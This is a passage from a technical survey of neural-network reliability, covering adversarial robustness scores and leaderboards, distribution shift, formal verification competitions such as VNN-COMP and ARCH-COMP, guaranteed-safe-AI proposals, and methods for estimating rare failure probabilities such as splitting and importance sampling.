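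Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is meant for testers who know how the network processes its input. Such a tester can skip the rounding step when calculating slopes. When they did this for a 121-layer ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 if the network had no rounding step and 0.102 if it had one, so rounding no longer made the network look safer. The fix works when the tester knows which step hides the slope, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. He was more worried about numerical effects that nobody notices.

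CLEVER is still often accurate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) found its scores close to the true minimum distance on networks small enough to compute that distance exactly. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of L with those from a method that guarantees its results. CLEVER's estimates were about 1% too low on average, which makes a network look slightly too robust. But at one point in one network's training, CLEVER estimated L at about 127, while its estimates at all other points were below 4. Only a comparison with the guaranteed method could show that this estimate was wrong.

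A weak attack still gives a valid upper bound on robustness, and a loose proof still gives a valid lower bound. An estimated bound can be wrong in either direction, so it may help compare networks but can't support a guarantee.

### Where the leaderboards stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 robust models on four RobustBench rankings in July 2026. None of the models was newer than 2024. The most robust model on each ranking came from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues.

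| Photographs and largest change allowed | Correct on unchanged photos | Correct under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network on unchanged photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 on each value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 on each value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 on each value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

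A 2019 model by Carmon that RobustBench still distributes scores 59.53% on the test in the first row, so the record rose by at most 16 points in five years. The best network still misclassifies about a quarter of small photographs when an attacker can make only changes that are hard to see.

Bunzel's main concern is the accuracy lost by making a network robust, which papers on new defences rarely report. On ImageNet, robust networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unchanged photographs than ordinary networks of the same design. The gap was about twice as large when they were compared with the best ordinary network of any design, but part of that difference comes from better design rather than from robust training. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth this many extra errors.

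### Corruption and natural shift

Most changes that affect camera images are large and not caused by an attacker. To test robustness to some of these changes, researchers apply synthetic damage such as blur, fog or sensor noise to ordinary test photographs. The corruption error is the share of wrong answers, averaged over the kinds and strengths of damage. If a network misclassifies 10% of foggy photographs, 20% of blurred ones and 30% of noisy ones, its corruption error is 20%. RobustBench has a separate ranking for robustness to such damage, based on CIFAR-10-C, a damaged version of CIFAR-10.

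In a natural distribution shift, the test photographs are unedited but come from a new place, time or device. Robustness to such a shift is usually measured by the drop in accuracy from the original test set to the new one. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites a network that scored 86.2% on ImageNet but averaged 68.6% on five shifted versions, a drop of 17.6 points. Its developers had made it by training a general-purpose model further on ImageNet. Averaging the network's weights with those from before this further training raised the two scores to 87.1% and 77.4%, reducing the drop to 9.7 points.

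A network can do better on shifted data because it is better overall. On many datasets, accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on the original data. Researchers therefore also report effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data lies above that line. If the line predicts 70% for a network that scores 76%, its effective robustness is 6 points. Corso and colleagues found this linear pattern in wildlife camera photographs and satellite images, but results on cancer slides from different hospitals were much more scattered.

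### Do gains on one measure carry over to others?

Corso and colleagues studied whether a network that does well on one measure of reliability also does well on the rest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded the work and published a summary for policymakers. The researchers analysed 234 existing image classifiers and trained 287 more. Each network had one of three tasks: recognising 182 animal species in photographs from wildlife cameras, sorting satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, or detecting cancer in tissue slides. Each network received five scores, on which higher is better and 1 is normally the best possible.

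| Property | How the study scored it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Share correct on data like the training data |
| Robustness to shift | Accuracy after a shift divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over two natural shifts and one set of mild corruptions |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack, at 3/255 on each value, divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | How closely the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
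| Detection of foreign inputs | How well four detection methods separate familiar images from unrelated ones, such as pure noise |

R² was below 0.2 for most pairs of scores, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. But calibration and robustness to shift rose together on all three tasks, and ordinary accuracy had a weak negative relationship with robustness to attack. The researchers had first subtracted the average for each type of training method, so these figures compare networks trained in similar ways. Picking the most accurate of several similarly trained networks is therefore an unreliable way to get a robust one.

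The results were more mixed on whether a training method that improves one score also improves others. Training on attacked images was the only method that consistently made networks more robust to attack. Rescaling a network's confidence after training usually improved calibration and left the other scores unchanged. But combining several networks improved every score except the detection of foreign inputs and raised the average of the five scores by 0.12. Starting from a network already trained on other images raised the average by about 0.08, as did adding randomly edited copies of the training images.

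These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they compare the best network in each group with the best baseline, and a larger group has more chances to produce a lucky result. CSET's summary gives adding edited images as an example of a method with no clear benefit for calibration, but the paper reports that the best of these networks gained most in calibration.

The average can hide a serious weakness. A network that scores 0.95 on four properties and zero under attack averages 0.76, the same as one that scores 0.76 on all five. CSET advises standards bodies against a single test of reliability and recommends choosing the properties that matter for each use.

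### Are small pixel changes the wrong test?

A wildlife camera's images from a new site have different backgrounds and lighting, but no one has deliberately altered their pixels. Robustness to pixel changes of 3/255 may therefore reveal little about how the network will perform there. Corso and colleagues' results support this objection. Training on attacked images made the wildlife networks much more robust to attack but reduced their ordinary accuracy and their robustness to new conditions. On the other two tasks, it had no consistent effect on robustness to shift. Robustness to one kind of shift also only weakly predicted robustness to another.

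RobustBench replies that small-change robustness has uses in security, in adapting networks to new tasks, in making their decisions easier to interpret, and in resisting kinds of change absent from training. Most of these are good reasons to study robust networks, but they don't show that a score under AutoAttack predicts failures in real use. Security is a more direct answer to the objection, because some attackers can edit pixels. CSET gives content moderation as a case where robustness to attack is important, and medical imaging as one where it usually matters less. But someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can also crop it, rotate it or add a border, and none of these is a small change to each pixel.

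Another advantage of small pixel changes is that the set of permitted changes is defined exactly, which makes it possible to prove a lower limit on robust accuracy. A test on snowy streets can only sample the ways a street might look different in snow, because nobody can list them all. Still, a hospital choosing a cancer detector would learn more from its accuracy on another hospital's slides than from a proven limit on its accuracy under pixel changes that no scanner makes.

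## Can it be proved that a system never fails?

A certificate for an image classifier covers small changes to one photograph. When a network has only a few inputs, a proof can cover far more, such as every position and speed of a nearby aircraft within stated limits. Formal verification takes a set of inputs and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample, an input for which it fails.

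### Bounds and splits

Most of the networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The two neurons always cancel, so y is always 0.5. Suppose the property is y > 0, and a verifier has to prove it.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The method treats the two outputs as unrelated, so it allows the first to be 0 while the second is 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5 for y. The opposite case gives an upper bound of 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y > 0.

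Splitting the input set into equal pieces tightens them:

| Number of pieces | Bounds on y in every piece | Is y > 0 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Yes |

A better method tracks the input that both neurons share. Between 0 and 1, each neuron outputs exactly x, so y = x − x + 0.5 = 0.5, and the proof needs no splitting.

This is harder when a neuron can be either on or off. Let x lie between −1 and 1 instead. ReLU(x) now bends at zero, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. It is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least ax, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives

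y ≥ ax − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (a − 0.5)x

With a = 0 or a = 1, this bound falls to −0.5 at one end of the range. The best slope, a = 0.5, gives y ≥ 0, which is just short of a proof. The verifier therefore splits on the neuron. If x is at least 0, both neurons output x, and if x is negative, both output 0, so y = 0.5 in both cases.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes bounds for a piece and discards the piece if they prove the property. If it finds a counterexample there, it stops. Otherwise it splits the piece and tries again. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on branch and bound with straight-line bounds, run on graphics processors. In the name of the winner, α,β-CROWN, α refers to the optimised slopes and β to how the tool accounts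 for each split when computing bounds.

The number of pieces can grow very fast. Cutting each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same to the 3,072 values in a small photograph gives far too many to check. Tools for image networks therefore usually split on whether neurons are on or off. Even 300 neurons have about 10^90 combinations, so the method works only if good bounds rule out nearly all of them, many at a time.

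### Why verification is hard

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. An incomplete verifier may stop and report "unknown". Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the example showed.

Some tools in the competition are not sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Other tools offer probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for their exact methods.

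No known method is both complete and fast on every network, because verification is NP-hard. The usual argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. It asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such neuron for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, so that output reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

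The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in logic. To detect these values, a second output sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over every variable x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property to verify is that no input makes the first output at least 1 and the second zero. This holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to decide every 3-SAT formula quickly.

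That result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that four tools solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables.

### The aircraft-avoidance networks

The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

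Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified these networks in *Reluplex* (2017) and wrote ten properties for them. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

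The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, three tools settled all 186. They proved that the network obeys the stated rule in 139 checks and found a counterexample, a situation in which it breaks the rule, in the other 47. Such a situation may not lead to a collision, because the network issues new advice as the aircraft move. The checks also don't measure how often these situations would arise.

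### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Teams get 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lose 150 for a wrong answer, and get none for "unknown" or a timeout. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation.

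| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Regular and extended benchmarks | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Regular instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Proofs by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples by the winner | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Instances the winner did not solve | 124 | 209 |
| Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, all tools | 62 | 1,135 |

The bottom four rows cover only the regular benchmarks, and the 2025 figures use the stricter of two scoring rules. α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the instances in 2025 and 94% in 2026. These shares don't measure progress, because the benchmarks changed and because one set of small text classifiers supplied 1,080 instances in both years.

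The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and gave no wrong answers on the regular benchmarks.

Most of the wrong answers in 2026 came from one new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The remaining 180 are more worrying because some came from established tools. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, gave 94, and the winner gave one. A program can give wrong answers even when the method it uses is sound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses a sound method of computing bounds, gave 14 wrong answers on the 3-SAT networks.

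The competition can also miss wrong proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 instances with vision transformers, which are image networks related to language models, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose tools that claim false proofs. ACT's perfect score is somewhat suspect, because it solved only a quarter of the instances on another image benchmark and gave wrong answers elsewhere.

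Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would remove most of the need to trust the verifier.

### Networks inside a control loop

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own next input, so checking one decision at a time is not enough. Verifiers for control loops compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in. They start from a set of initial states, bound the network's possible commands, apply the equations of motion to the set for a short time step, and repeat. Each step can add states that the system can't actually reach, and after many steps the set can become too large to prove anything.

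ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that doesn't rank its entrants, compares tools for proving that a system never fails. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, including a car keeping its distance, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. One tool, CORA, proved the required property in 14 of 23 instances, refuted it in 7 and left 2 undecided. The spacecraft looked stable in simulated runs, but its reachable set, the computed set of states it could get into, grew extremely large.

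One of the 14 proofs covers less than the benchmark requires. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states.

Training a controller on sets of states rather than single states can make it much easier to verify. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a robot-navigation network trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one trained in the ordinary way.

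The results of tool comparisons also depend on the set-up. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested tools on 12 instances from the previous year's competition, treating time as discrete steps. CORA solved eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. CORA left an airplane problem and an attitude-control problem undecided, although it settled both in ARCH-COMP 2026, where its team had tuned it for each benchmark.

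### Assumptions about the pilot and the clock

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend, shows how much a verdict depends on the model of the world. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark, another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending towards it. The network gives new advice every second, and the pilot can follow it with a stronger or weaker acceleration. CORA checked two assumptions about the pilot:

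| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

Whether the same networks pass at 22.5 feet per second depends on how the pilot behaves. Neither column covers a pilot who ignores the advice or responds late.

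The specification is also narrow. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are too close both vertically and horizontally. The benchmark checks only whether they come within 100 feet vertically during a ten-second period that starts 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. A refuted instance therefore isn't a near-collision, because the aircraft have at least 15 seconds left to move apart. Even if an instance is proved, a near-collision could still happen in those last 15 seconds.

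Verification tools can add their own assumptions. In ARCH-COMP, immrax models the controller as adjusting its commands continuously, but the benchmarks specify a controller that holds each command until the next sample. The proofs from immrax therefore apply to a slightly different system from the one the benchmarks specify.

### When the property is about language

Specifications are even harder to write for text. The 1,080 text instances in VNN-COMP come from two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and recognising medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, and a language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the variants and asked whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly.

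In 2026 the leading tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. These results don't apply directly to sentences, because a new paraphrase can fall outside a proved box, and the point that refutes a box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also cover only the final network, which has about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), not the language model that produces its inputs.

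### Rounding errors

Proofs usually assume that a network computes exactly, but computers round numbers, so even the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

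The rule for accepting counterexamples had a large effect on the rankings. On a benchmark with 200 instances from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. When the organisers accepted only counterexamples that broke the property exactly on their own computer, none of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and it came first. When they allowed a discrepancy of one millionth, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong, and it came last.

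Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only with a tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle borderline cases, because the reference computer also rounds.

A developer can reduce the problem of rounding errors by proving the property with a margin, such as y > 0.001 instead of y > 0, as long as rounding can't shift the output by that much. Some tools, including PyRAT, can also account for rounding in their bounds. But developers often store a network's weights at lower precision to make it run faster, and a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the lower-precision version.

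### How large a network can be

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks in VNN-COMP range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, though some of these instances allow changes to only a single pixel. The same tool failed on 77 of 200 instances for the vision transformers, which have only about 70,000 parameters, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a basic method could already prove. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, by how much, and how many neurons the bounds leave undecided.

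Longer time limits help only partly. Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image networks to be easy to certify and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), and on 14% of the checks for the worst network. Such timeouts lower a network's certified accuracy.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16, and its output can depend on about 1,500 words of context. These results give no reason to think that branch and bound could soon prove a useful property of a whole model that large.

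### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proof could still play a central part in making advanced AI safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm never happens.

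Supporters of this approach argue that testing isn't enough, because a highly capable system may meet situations that no tester tried, and one failure could be catastrophic. They also don't need to verify every neuron of a large model, because a smaller program could allow the model's plans only if they come with valid proofs that they are safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro add that finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is simple, so people could use proofs from an AI system they don't trust. Vibecheck's second place is modest evidence that AI can also make the tools easier to build.

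Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. Such a guarantee needs an accurate model and detailed knowledge of the starting conditions. Engineers can often supply both for a machine, but nobody can supply them for a human body exposed to a new pathogen or a society exposed to a persuasive chatbot. Dickson doubts that more capable AI will soon change this, because much of the missing information must be measured and can't be worked out by reasoning.

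Supporters can answer that a world model needn't be exact if it includes everything that might plausibly happen. That works for VerticalCAS, where an engineer can list a range of pilot responses and prove safety for all of them. But widening the range makes the property harder to prove, and eventually makes it false. For a chatbot, the list of plausible human reactions has no obvious end, and nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice to put in the specification.

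The critics therefore seem right about broad guarantees for general-purpose systems, at least for now. Their objection is much weaker against narrow guarantees. For example, proving that a robot arm's controller never commands more than a set speed doesn't require a model of society. The proof holds whichever AI system plans the arm's movements, as long as every command must pass through that controller.

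## How can the frequency of very rare failures be estimated?

When a proof is out of reach, developers have to estimate the failure probability from tests. If a system fails with probability p, the share of failures in N independent tests has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pN), as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes. The typical relative error is the square root of this, so an error of 10% requires

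N = 100(1 − p)/p ≈ 100/p

In other words, the tester has to see about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million tests, this takes about 100 million tests. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. If each test is a one-second simulation, one computer would need more than three years to run the 100 million tests.

Shorter runs may find no failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports no collisions in 2,000 plain simulations of a commercial truck's planning software, although two guided searches each found some within 300 runs. Those searches show that failures exist but not how often they happen. To estimate the probability, a tester has to favour inputs that are more likely to cause failures, then correct the estimate for that bias. This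 requires control over the inputs, which usually means working in a simulator.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure, such as the pedestrian detector's s(x) = 0.5 − confidence. Suppose the confidence is at most 0.8 on one frame in ten. It is at most 0.7 on one in ten of those frames, and at most 0.5 on one in ten of that smaller group. The failure probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 0.1.

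In general, for rising levels L₁, L₂, and so on up to a final level of zero,

P(s(X) ≥ 0) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ 0 | s(X) ≥ L₍K−1₎)

where K is the number of levels and the bar means "given that". The idea goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particle transmission. Webb and colleagues adapted a version that sets the levels automatically:

1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
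2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy by making M small random moves, rejecting any move that takes the score below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps common inputs common and rare ones rare.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

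For a failure probability of 10⁻¹², the procedure passes through 12 levels. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per input at each level, it evaluates the network about 10⁸ times, whereas plain sampling would need about 10¹⁴ evaluations for a 10% error. In the ideal case, where the moves make the copies fully independent, the procedure's error would also be about 10%, because each of the 12 levels would add 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009 to the relative variance.

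Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of them. Both methods correctly gave zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for a plain sampling run.

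If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. They then report zero, but this does not prove that no failure exists.

Splitting can also be biased when the moves don't spread the copies out enough. Keeping a quarter or a half of the inputs at each level gave less accurate results than keeping a tenth, particularly with few moves. CIFAR-10 photographs needed more moves than images of handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many values. On a network with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling, which took about an hour. Splitting can be checked this way only where failures are common enough for plain sampling to find them.

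Splitting works best when near misses are close to actual failures. Suppose a detector misses anyone standing beside one particular advertisement but detects people with high confidence in every similar scene. The scores for those scenes don't show that a failure is near, so splitting will probably discard all the inputs close to it. The estimate will then be too low, and the tester will have no warning.

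Driving companies already use this approach, which engineers call subset simulation. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests driving systems, practitioners said the method's main limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

### Importance sampling

Splitting needs a graded score, but many tests report only whether the system failed. Importance sampling can work with a yes-or-no result. The tester draws inputs from a proposal q, a distribution that makes failures more common than they are in use, and then weights the results:

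estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here cᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. If a condition is ten times as common under q as it is in use, each failure under that condition counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected under q.

Consider again the detector that misses 1 pedestrian frame in 10,000 by day, 1 in 1,000 at dusk and 1 in 50 on rainy nights. The tester can choose the condition but not the exact frame, so the result of each test is still partly random. For this situation, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derive the proposal that gives the smallest error:

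q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

where f(x) is the chance of failure under condition x, and ∝ means "in proportion to".

| Condition | Share of driving | Share of tests | Expected misses in 100,000 tests | Weight of each miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 62.7% | 6.3 | 1.436 |
| Dusk | 8% | 17.6% | 17.6 | 0.454 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 19.7% | 394 | 0.102 |

The weighted misses add up to about 57, which gives the correct failure probability of 0.00057. For a 10% error, this proposal needs about 63,000 tests, compared with 175,000 for plain sampling.

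Testing each condition in proportion to the failures it causes would be no more accurate than plain sampling. It would put 70% of the tests on rainy nights and leave few for daytime. Each daytime miss would have a weight of almost 6, so one miss more or less would change the estimate a lot.

The number of tests needed falls much further when the tester can predict failures precisely. If the chosen input determines the result, f(x) is always 0 or 1, and the best proposal draws only inputs that fail. Renganathan and Booth (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate the proposal.

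### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict f(x). They studied a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. The condition they could choose was the shape of the track for the car and the starting pose for the humanoid.

It was difficult to find enough failures to train the predictor. One trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its entire training had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. But earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the training records showed which starting poses had led to falls. So the researchers trained the predictor on those records, with the stage of training as an extra input.

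To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, accepting each with probability √f(x), until they accepted one. They then ran the agent from that condition and weighted the result. The predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right. If all its predictions are ten times too high, the relative frequencies of the tests stay the same, and the weights still give a correct estimate.

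| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median runs to find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving when searching for a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the researchers calculated the saving for each agent separately. They required the estimated failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability.

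The estimation savings were 14 and 34 times, far smaller than the search savings. A search needs to find only one failure, while an estimate has to cover every important kind. A factor of three is also a much looser target than a 10% error. The search savings in computing time fall to 27 times for driving and 61 times for the humanoid when the time spent training the predictor is included.

Even a rough estimate can help developers choose between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In plain testing, 36 never fell, so developers would have had to pick one of those at random. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable.

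The approach assumes that the way the final agent fails is related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler strategy, rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training, found no failures in one humanoid agent, although that agent could still fall. The learned predictor did better because it could generalise to new poses, but it can't be expected to anticipate a kind of failure that appears only late in training.

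### Systems that act in many steps

Importance sampling often becomes inaccurate when there are many random inputs, because errors in the ratios p/q multiply. A starting condition is one input, but an aircraft also meets new gusts and sensor errors throughout a flight. A simulation with 200 steps and six random disturbances per step has 1,200 random inputs. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at each step. If each ratio is 10% too high, the product over 200 steps is about 190 million times too high.

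*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling* makes the problem smaller by learning a rule for choosing one disturbance at a time. A small neural network takes the current state, such as the aircraft's height and angle, and proposes the next disturbance. The method repeatedly runs the simulation and adjusts the network to make failures and near-failures more common.

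The study compared this method with plain sampling and two other ways of adapting the proposal. The cross-entropy method refits a proposal to the most dangerous runs so far, but the version tested ignored the current state. The other used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to choose disturbances. Each estimate used 50,000 runs, and the table shows the average error over ten trials.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
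|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The "true" failure rates are estimates from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced only about 196 failures, so the "true" rate is uncertain by about 7%. The state-dependent method's 6% error is therefore about as small as we could detect with this comparison.

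In the F-16 test, the network learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up. The controller then delayed the pull-up, and more of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Such a pattern also gives engineers a specific weakness to fix.

### When the tests miss a kind of failure

The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy proposal learned to push it in only one direction, so its estimates were on average 54% below the true rate. The ten trials still agreed closely, with a spread of about 5 percentage points, so agreement between repeated trials of a biased procedure is poor evidence that the estimate is right.

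Now suppose that a car fails on 2 trips in 100,000, and half of these failures happen on icy bridges. Icy bridges occur on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car fails on a tenth of those trips. If the proposal includes an icy bridge in only 1 test in 10 million, 1,000 tests will almost certainly include none, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one of the tests does include a failure on an icy bridge, that failure will have a weight of 1,000, and the estimate will jump to about 100%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

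To reduce the risk for the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a predictor that assigns a higher chance of failure to starting poses unlike those in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided tests and using the plain-sampling estimate if plain sampling finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as plain sampling alone.

Another option is to use several proposals at once, so that they can cover different failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combined this idea with the rising levels of splitting. One test problem had two inputs, three separate failure regions and a true failure rate of about 1 in 290. With 200 tests per round, an older method with a single proposal had a typical error of 73%, while the new method with four proposals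 had an error of 16%.

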